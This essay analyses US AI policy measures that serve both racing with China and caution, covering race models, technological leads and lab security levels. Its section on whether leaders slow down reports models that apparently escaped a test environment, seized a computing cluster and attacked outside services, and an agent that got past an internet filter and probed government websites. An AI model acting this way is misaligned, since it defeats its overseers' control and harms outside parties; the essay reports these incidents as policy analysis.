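# AI Policies That Serve Both Racing and Caution, and How to Classify Them

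## What racing and caution mean in AI policy

Two worries recur in the US debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One is that China will build the most capable systems before the US does. The other is that AI will do serious harm no matter who builds it, because terrorists use it to make weapons or because it escapes human control. People who worry mostly about China tend to want speed, while people who worry mostly about harm tend to want care. Even so, some people in each group support protecting AI companies from spies, having the government test AI models for biological and cyber dangers, checking where AI chips are, and controlling who gets computing power.

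*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends some version of all four. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

Their proposals use a few technical terms. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its developer's protections. Compute is the computing power that labs use to train and run AI, and it comes mostly from advanced chips that very few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues put the correlation between compute and performance on standard benchmarks at over 95 percent. Chips are physical objects,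 so a government can count them and stop them at a border.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them any longer. It could happen gradually, as companies and armies hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. It could also happen if someone released a dangerous system on purpose, or if AI that does its own AI research improved faster than its safeguards.

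### One strategy, both kinds of measure

The strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

On deterrence between superpowers, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no major state will let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival keeps control of it, every other state is at the rival's mercy, and if the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. So each state has reason to sabotage a rival project that looks threatening, and each knows that the others have the same reason. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. To keep the deterrence stable, they want governments to spell out the steps of escalation (from spying through covert tampering and open cyberattack to physical strikes), develop more cyberattacks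 that could disable an AI project, site data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection that a rival can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service.

They also claim that this standoff already exists. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they call it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme.

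Nonproliferation concerns terrorists and small hostile states, whose behaviour is harder to predict and so harder to deter. Sellers of high-end chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would compare declared stocks with the chips in the data centre. Software built into each chip would report its rough location and could disable the chip if it was in the wrong country. Labs would guard their model weights well enough to stop a well-financed terrorist group or an ideologically motivated employee from stealing them. They would also filter requests for help with weapons and check who their customers are. The government would test those protections itself, partly because much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified.

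Competitiveness covers economic and military strength. Its largest item is domestic chip factories, because the West depends on Taiwan for high-end AI chips and a Chinese invasion would cut the supply. It also includes drone production, easier visas for AI scientists, legal duties for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), and policies to keep politics stable while automation spreads.

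Export controls appear in two of these three parts, for quite different reasons. They keep chips away from terrorists under nonproliferation, and under competitiveness they are listed with domestic manufacturing as a way to guarantee access to chips. The paperwork would be much the same in both cases.

The document as a whole is also hard to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues compare low, medium and high degrees of control and choose the medium option every time. They reject both unrestricted acceleration and a pause, and they want mandatory testing rather than a hands-off government or nationalised labs. To decide whether this amounts to racing or caution, readers have to define both terms and then classify each recommendation separately.

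### Racing

Racing means developing AI faster, or accepting more risk, to stay ahead of or overtake a rival. This definition includes the motive, so a lab that trains a larger model because customers will pay for it isn't racing China, even if it is moving fast.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a narrower definition. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. An actor races to AGI, in their sense, if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to speed up its own development and reach AGI first. They also think that a race needs a finish line, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. Their finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough for whoever has it to dominate the whole world.

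A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questions whether any such line exists, because Chinese labs would probably follow closely behind an American breakthrough. The broader definition avoids this dispute. A government can hurry to stay ahead of another without believing that the contest will ever end, and many officials who want to beat China have probably never considered whether it will.

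Faster AI development is often riskier, and researchers who model races usually link the two. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more immediately and sped up their progress, but it raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led participants to develop less safely. The experiment captures the temptation to trade safety for speed well, but it simplifies in two ways that matter for policy. It ties speed to risk, although governments can speed up development by spending more money without changing safety rules. It also limits the setback to the participant who took the risk, whereas a state that loses control of a powerful AI endangers every other state too.

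"Racing" can mean an aim, a way of acting or a way of talking, and each can occur without the others.

A government can have the aim of racing without the conduct. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw two priorities from the view that a country should race. It should avoid slowing its own development, and it should try to slow its competitors'. A government that only tries to slow its competitors wants to win, but its own labs go no faster and take no more risk than before.

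Talk of a race is even easier to separate from racing itself. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. Rendall and colleagues find plenty of the narrative in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet the US has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US hasn't consistently raced, which follows only if racing includes slowing the rival. If racing means how fast American labs go and how much risk they take, chip sales to China are weak evidence about it.

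Talk of a race can still affect policy. Chatham House (2023), the London think tank, accepts "race" as a turn of phrase while governments are drafting strategies, but expects trouble once they have to put structural measures into practice. Abiri (2025) describes that trouble in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. One of his examples is a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but which never became law. Its supporters used talk of a race to justify accepting more risk, warning that without the ban the US would lose to China.

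The race narrative may also influence China. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but they fear it may feel compelled to try if American talk of a race takes hold.

### Caution

Caution means giving up speed, money or freedom of action to lower the chance of serious harm from AI. The definition requires a sacrifice because some safety improvements happen without one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that models make fewer basic mistakes simply because they get more capable. A lab that gets this improvement while building a better product has given up nothing. Resistance to deliberate attack doesn't come automatically with capability, so a lab has to give something up to get it.

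Caution can mean going slower. Hendrycks and colleagues end by describing AI research carried out by AI itself, supervised by several countries and slow enough for people to inspect. They note that thorough human review slows a machine-speed process to human speed.

Caution can also mean devoting more resources to safeguards. Tests of containment and attempts to break a model's protections use compute that could have gone into the next model. One proposal is to track the fraction of a project's compute that goes to upgrading its safeguards, which is a rare measurable form of caution.

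Caution can also mean that a lab or a state commits to halt if tests show a dangerous ability or if its estimate of the chance of disaster passes some limit. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a greater than ten percent risk of losing control. But they don't trust voluntary halts, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger them and because nobody could check whether the other side had stopped.

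A rich lab can spend heavily on safeguards without slowing down. Another can run at full speed with a firm commitment to stop at a certain point, which limits its freedom of action long before it causes any delay. Going slower may even hinder work on safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present, on their opponents' behalf, the argument that safety researchers need capable models to study, so a slowdown in AI would also slow safety research. If that is right, a delay improves safety less than its length suggests.

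### What a policy can change

Asking whether a policy is "for" racing or caution combines several effects that are better considered separately. A policy can change how fast the US develops AI. It can also change the US lead, which is the gap in time or capability between the best American systems and a rival's best. It can change the strength of safeguards, and the ability of the two countries to reach an agreement and check that each side keeps it. A policy can change any one of these without changing the others.

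Speed and lead are the two that people most often confuse. In an invented example, the best American and Chinese systems both improve by 12 points a year on some test, and the Chinese systems trail by 6 points, or half a year. If a policy cuts Chinese progress to 8 points a year, the gap after a year is 10 points, or ten months of American progress, even though the US has not sped up. If a policy instead speeds up the US to 15 points a year, and China copies the new methods and matches that pace, the gap stays at 6 points. But the US now covers 6 points in less than five months, so its lead in time has shrunk even though both countries are moving faster.

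Abiri, drawing on Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent within thirteen months. American systems kept improving during that time, but their lead shrank because Chinese systems improved more.

Safeguards can change without affecting speed or lead. If a lab starts verifying that a customer is a working virologist before unlocking a model's advanced biology capabilities, this doesn't delay its next model.

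The ability to agree matters because of a problem that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The table shows the payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
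| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

The US scores more by racing whether China holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), and the same goes for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this as the view of those who support racing, and then dispute it. Even on the supporters' view, an agreement that each side could verify would be worth having, because it would let a country hold back without fear of ending up with 0.

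Two kinds of verification are easy to confuse. Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner or seller says it is. Agreement verification means checking that the parties to an international agreement on AI keep to it. The US could verify the location of every chip it exports without such an agreement, but knowing where the chips are would presumably make an agreement easier to police.

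### Four test cases

The next table applies the four effects to four simple policies. The entries are rough expectations, with everything else held equal.

| Policy | US speed | US lead | Safeguards | Ability to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre subsidy without conditions | Up | Up, unless the rival matches it | No direct change | Down, if the rival sees it as racing |
| Ban on chip exports to the rival | Little direct change | Up, if the ban holds | No direct change in US labs | Could go either way |
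| Training pause by the US alone | Down | Down | Up only if labs use the time | Could go either way |
| Better-guarded lab | Slightly down | Safer from theft | Up against theft, little change otherwise | Down, if the rival can see less |

The data-centre subsidy is racing if Congress passes it to stay ahead of China, but not if Congress passes it purely for construction jobs, even though the effect on speed is the same. If labs had to reserve a share of the new compute for safety research, the package would contain some caution, since they could have used that share to train a larger model.

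The export ban can widen the US lead, which fits the aim of racing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect a racing country to do this to its competitors. But the ban alone neither speeds up US development nor adds risk at home. American chipmakers lose sales, and whether accepting that loss counts as caution depends on the ban's purpose, which can differ between officials who sign the same order. It counts if the purpose is to keep chips from people who would use them to build weapons, but not if the purpose is only to hold China back. The concern about weapons is why Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium.

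A training pause is caution in the sense of going slower if its purpose is to reduce harm. It improves safeguards only if labs use the time to work on them. Its effect on the lead depends almost entirely on who else pauses. If the US pauses alone, its rival catches up, but if both pause and each can check on the other, the gap stays roughly the same. People arguing about "a pause" therefore need to specify which of these two policies they mean.

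A lab that guards its model weights better spends some money and gives up some convenience, but the weights become harder for China to copy and for terrorists to obtain. Better security can therefore both protect a lead over China and reduce harm. It does very little about a model that misbehaves while its own developer is using it.

The effect of lab security on agreement is less obvious. Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to withstand terrorists and disloyal insiders, but advise against trying to keep out the most capable states. They think trying would drive away foreign researchers and make sabotage and escalation more likely. The standoff they describe relies on each side knowing roughly what the other is building, and for now much of that knowledge comes from spying. If no foreign intelligence service could penetrate a lab, the rival would have to guess what it was building, unless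 inspections replaced espionage.

### Dual-purpose, dual-use and shared backing

A dual-purpose measure is a policy that serves both racing and caution, or that people support on the grounds that it does. The similar term "dual-use" describes a technology with both civilian and military applications. An AI chip is dual-use because it can run a hospital's software or help to design a missile. A rule that requires the chip to report its location may be dual-purpose. Neither property implies the other. For example, a government programme to mass-produce drones involves dual-use technology but may serve only military competition.

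Under the definition of a dual-purpose measure, a policy's effects can differ from what its supporters hope for. Votes, statements and careers can show who supports a policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a *WIRED* report that traces the chip export controls to a small group of people who had overlapped at a Washington think tank and a White House office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. His career shows that one person can be concerned about both China and catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that the controls reduced the risk of catastrophe.

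Agreement among a policy's supporters can't establish what effects it has, because they might all be wrong about the same thing. A policy might also serve both racing and caution but have few supporters.

People within each camp also disagree. Among those who want to beat China, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a faction that opposes government testing of models because it thinks testing would curb innovation and let China win. The same faction opposes export controls and would sell chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries. Saying that both sides support a policy therefore usually means that some people on each side do.

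Two sides can also support the same policy when only one of them relies on a prediction about what will happen afterward. An export ban satisfies supporters who only want the US ahead as soon as the gap widens. Those who want safer AI support the ban because a lead is supposed to allow time for safety work, so they gain nothing until a lab or government uses that time to make AI safer.

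## Whether a technological lead makes caution possible

A measure that widens the US lead can serve both racing and caution if the lead ends up being spent on safety.

That argument needs four things to be true:

- The measure widens the lead.
- A wider lead lets the leader slow down, or move resources into safety, before the rival catches up.
- The leader uses the lead that way.
- The rival doesn't react in a way that cancels the gain.

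Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the US could use part of its lead to do extra alignment work (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) while AI was rapidly improving itself. In his view, it could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

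The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, makes a more detailed case in its 2026 report on automated AI research. The report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" such research. IFP takes pacing to mean setting risk thresholds in advance. If a company's automated research crossed one, the government would encourage the company to move staff and compute into safety work or products. IFP wants to extend the US lead partly because a longer lead would make such restraint easier to justify.

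### How much time a lead buys

IFP estimates that the US is about eight months ahead of China in AI capability because it has roughly ten times as much computing power. IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise that ratio to well over 100, which would add several months to the lead. Stopping adversarial distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, could add about seven more months. IFP thinks the lead might exceed two years in the best case.

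The seven-month figure is an estimate from US industry, which has an interest in getting help against its competitors. Chip controls also have less effect than the ratios suggest, since a tenfold improvement in the compute advantage adds only several months. One reason is that training methods keep improving. IFP says training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the compute could train an equally capable model no more than about a year later, if it learned the new methods as they appeared.

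How long the US could be cautious with an eight-month lead depends on how much it slowed down. If it stopped completely and China kept its pace, China would catch up in eight months. If the US slowed to half speed, China would catch up in sixteen months, having made sixteen months of progress while the US made eight. A two-year lead would triple both figures. These estimates slightly understate the time available, since Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. They also ignore theft of model weights, which could end the lead at once.

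In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh calls this strategy "burn the lead". In his version, the US government builds a lead of at least a year, develops AI that is as controllable as possible, and then uses the lead for automated alignment research. By IFP's estimate, the US does not yet have a lead that long.

A shorter lead can be useful even if AI development doesn't slow down. IFP expects that by the end of 2026, Chinese organisations will be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. It estimates this leaves the US about four months to strengthen its defences. Companies could spend those months fixing software while continuing to develop their next models on schedule.

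Abiri objects that technological advantages in AI disappear within months, so it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for them. That is a good objection to abolishing safety rules to go faster, but a weaker one to blocking distillation, which widens the lead without removing safeguards. But if leads are as short-lived as he thinks, whoever gains a few months has to use them almost immediately.

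### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a lead affects safety. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

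A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by a gap, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. An AI that it built that way would be worth just under s − Δ to it, on average. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore cuts its precautions to win if

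s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

For example, suppose the gap is 0.2, a fifth of what a team gains by dropping all its precautions, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by losing and almost 0.3 by undercutting, so it would undercut. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4, where both options are worth 0.2 to the follower. The risk of disaster is then 60 percent.

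| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the risk from 60 to 40 percent, as advocates of a lead hope. But an export ban might also convince Chinese leaders that an American victory would be worse for them than they had thought. If enmity rises to 0.75, the whole gain disappears, and at 0.8 the risk is slightly higher than before the ban. These numbers are invented, but in general, as long as the leader falls short of total safety, a measure reduces risk only if it increases the gap by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. The enmity that matters here is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to undercut.

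In the model, the gap is the leader's distance from the runner-up, whoever that is. If the leading American lab's closest competitor is another American lab, holding back China doesn't let the leader take more care. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually means less danger.

The model assumes the leader will use its lead well. The leader gets nothing if there is a disaster, and it knows exactly how likely one is, so it spends as much of its lead on safety as the follower allows. A real company might underestimate the danger, or expect to make a lot of money before anything went wrong.

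Real governments may also be unable to adjust safety so finely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which uses game theory to model a race to superintelligence, lets them only pause completely or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, on the grounds that this is closer to how governments decide. If so, lengthening a lead slightly may make no difference until the lead is long enough to cover a complete pause.

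### Luck and information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less about each other, and found that ignorance is safest. The next table gives the overall risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and the maximum shown.

| What teams know | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 |
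|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 78% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. Which situation is worse depends on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much their capabilities vary.

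Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but added luck. The team with the higher score no longer wins for certain. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first team wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a score 0.2 higher than its rival's, a team wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better team always wins, as it did in the 2013 model.

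When the outcome of a race depends heavily on luck, the leader may lose even while it is ahead, which weakens the claim that it can slow down safely. But the follower also gains less by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races, where luck matters less, are usually more dangerous.

Two states that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sacrifice safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that, unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is larger, which makes public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. American scientists worried about the dangers of the first test but went ahead partly because they were uncertain about Germany's progress. The paper quotes Albert Einstein's remark, published in *Newsweek* in 1947,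 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

A lead may encourage caution only if the leader knows that it has one. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to watch Chinese AI research more closely. Finding that China was far behind would strengthen the case for caution in Washington, but finding that it was close could make the race more dangerous.

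A lead can even increase the danger directly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that learn over time how to make a technology safer and choose whether to wait or deploy it early. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, holds back from risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile and fairly capable laggard will gamble on an unsafe version because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

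This reverses the result of *Racing to the Precipice*, where a wider gap never makes things worse if enmity stays the same. The results differ because the follower in that paper always loses, so its recklessness never causes a disaster. Policymakers who think relations with China are very bad should therefore worry about a lead big enough to alarm China but too small to put it out of contention.

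### Whether the leader slows down

IFP says American companies could shift compute from automated research to alignment and security if the US had a larger lead. The leading companies have plenty to shift, since they now use more compute to develop their next models than to serve customers. But IFP also says the government and the labs haven't agreed on any guidelines for a sudden acceleration caused by automated research, which is when a lead would be most valuable.

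The US government may not want to use its lead for safety either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the government would consider a safety regime an important goal. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance, and in their view it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

Anthropic has made its caution depend on having a lead. It used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is fairly good evidence that a lab without a lead feels unable to stop, but weaker evidence that a lab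 with one would stop. Because the competitor could be American, a longer US lead over China might not change Anthropic's position.

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, both times because of an incident. According to IFP, several of its unreleased models broke out of a closed test environment in July, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold until 28 August.

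In September OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

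These pauses show that labs will sometimes stop in the middle of a race. The lead over China may have made stopping easier, but these accounts attribute the pauses to what the models had done, so we can't conclude that the lead was the reason. The August pause also lasted only two weeks, about 6 percent of an eight-month lead, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up most of its lead to make a model safer.

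*Racing to Ruin* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why incidents matter so much. It models firms that keep scaling up a dangerous technology until they choose to stop. In one version, the danger continues even after a firm stops scaling. The firm then takes the next step only if this would raise its profits, in percentage terms, by more than roughly

λ′ / (r + λ).

Here λ is the current yearly risk of disaster, λ′ is how much the next step would add to it, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. With a discount rate of 5 percent and a step that adds 0.3 percentage points of yearly risk, the firm needs a profit increase of more than 5 percent to go ahead if the current risk is 1 percent. If the current risk is 10 percent, an increase of just over 2 percent is enough, because the firm has less expected future profit to lose. If the next step adds no risk, the firm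 will take it for any increase in profit, however dangerous the technology already is.

In this model, firms stop when they believe that the next step is much more dangerous than the last. An escape from a test environment could easily convince a company of this, whereas a longer lead over China wouldn't. Temporary pauses also appear less stable than permanent ones, because firms that can restart can threaten to do so, and those threats can prolong the race.

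### How China might cancel the gain

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China's behaviour. Rendall and colleagues note that he seems to assume China wouldn't start a preventive war while the US was building superintelligence. For the plan to work afterwards, either Beijing would have to accept an American safety regime under pressure, or the US would have to disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses.

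They are unsure how likely a preventive war is. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. But they think the danger would be especially high if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. That is also when Aschenbrenner wanted the US to use its lead to slow down. Beijing might see a US pause for safety as its last chance to strike.

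Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), call a race to superintelligence self-defeating and discuss dangers that include preventive war. Rendall and colleagues also cite them for the point that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the US. Americans therefore might not be safe even if the US won the race and kept control of its AI.

China could also respond by speeding up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would leave less time to solve alignment and take resources away from safety research. They also think spying could make any advantage short-lived. Rendall and colleagues draw on this case against racing. Suppose a measure adds six months to the US lead but provokes a rivalry that brings dangerous AI a year closer. Even if the US spends all of the extra lead on safety, researchers end up with six months less than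 they would have had without the measure.

Rendall and colleagues prefer a form of caution that doesn't require a lead. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to align one has reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the US gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods wouldn't make either side slow down, but whoever built a superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to keep control of it.

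### Bargaining from a stronger position

IFP expects a larger lead to give the US more leverage in negotiations with China. Marsh is less confident. He considers each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning what it expects to get if talks fail. If the race is zero-sum, anything that improves the American alternative makes the Chinese one worse, so China has more reason to make a deal. But the US also has less reason to make a deal as racing becomes more attractive to it.

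A simple example shows both effects. Suppose an agreement to slow down would be worth 10 points in total, and the two countries can divide those points by adjusting its terms. Neither will accept less than it expects to get from racing.

| Situation | US expects from racing | China expects from racing | Points left to bargain over | Response to an even 5–5 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US slightly behind | 2 | 6 | 2 | China refuses |
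| The two are level | 4 | 4 | 2 | Both accept |
| US well ahead | 6 | 2 | 2 | US refuses |
| US well ahead, and racing is safer for both | 7 | 4 | None | US refuses |

In the first three rows, the US gains exactly what China loses, so there are always 2 points to bargain over. A deal remains possible, but its terms have to move in America's favour. If the terms are hard to adjust, for example because both sides insist on equal limits, a policy that makes China willing to negotiate can later lead the US to refuse a deal.

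The last row shows Marsh's greater worry. A policy that makes racing less likely to end in catastrophe improves both countries' alternative to an agreement, and eventually no possible agreement would leave both better off than continuing to race. Such a policy would still be good if it made racing safe enough, but it would be a problem if it made racing only a little safer and eliminated the chance of a much safer agreement.

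Marsh therefore thinks the effect depends on which side is reluctant. A bigger American lead may help if the US strongly wants a deal and China is reluctant, but it could make a deal harder to reach if both countries already want one. He would rather start with an agreement on mutual transparency and on verification at large data centres, which wouldn't limit the US strategically. He wants it soon, because every year of delay adds more chips for inspectors to find and gives China time to make more of its own.

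Talks might also work better if the leader has something to offer besides restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries falls within a certain range, and widening the lead could push the gap outside that range.

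## Protecting AI companies from espionage

An eight-month lead over China does the US little good if a spy can copy the model behind it. How well a lab can prevent this depends on what the spy is trying to steal.

### What a rival can take

Model weights are the most obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on them because they combine the results of everything that goes into training, including data, compute and research. RAND, a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights.

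A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. But nobody can recall a copy once it leaks. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

Training methods leak much more easily than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's work on weights to these methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Experts at their workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, a central idea behind today's language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

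Good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold improvement each year. If the US has ten times as much compute as China and keeps a year of such progress secret, its effective advantage is about thirtyfold. A spy who steals the methods reduces it to tenfold. If methods improved tenfold a year, which IFP thinks is possible, the stolen year would be worth as much as the entire advantage in chips.

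Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train them. China could use a new training method, while a terrorist group would have to sell it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make an exception for methods that improve models after training. Some of these are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a public model, possibly making it more dangerous.

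A rival that steals American labs' plans can learn which research to copy, which to skip because it has already failed, and how far ahead the labs are.

A rival can also copy a model's behaviour without breaking in, by training its own model on the other's outputs (distillation). Labs often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account may not have looked unusual. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses.

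| Target | What the thief can do immediately | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without its developer's protections | Chips to run it on |
| Methods | Usually very little | Chips, data and engineers to train a model |
| Plans | Choose research topics and estimate the gap | The ability to act on the information |
| Outputs collected at scale | Train another model to behave similarly | A fairly good model to start from, and chips |

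A company therefore can't protect everything by locking down its data centres. Doing so would help protect model weights, but methods and plans also leak through people, and distillation works through the product the company sells.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that people in AI policy now use. It is based partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

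| Level | Attackers | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and password rules |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Industry best practice across the whole company |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access to weights, and two independent layers of security |
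| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Critical protections in hardware, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | Weights on a fully isolated network except when serving customers, and eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 involve the same states but differ in how much priority those states give to an operation. SL4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the few that matter most to it. A government that believes it is in a race for superintelligence would probably count an operation against the leading American lab among those few. Talk of a race could therefore raise the level of security a lab needs.

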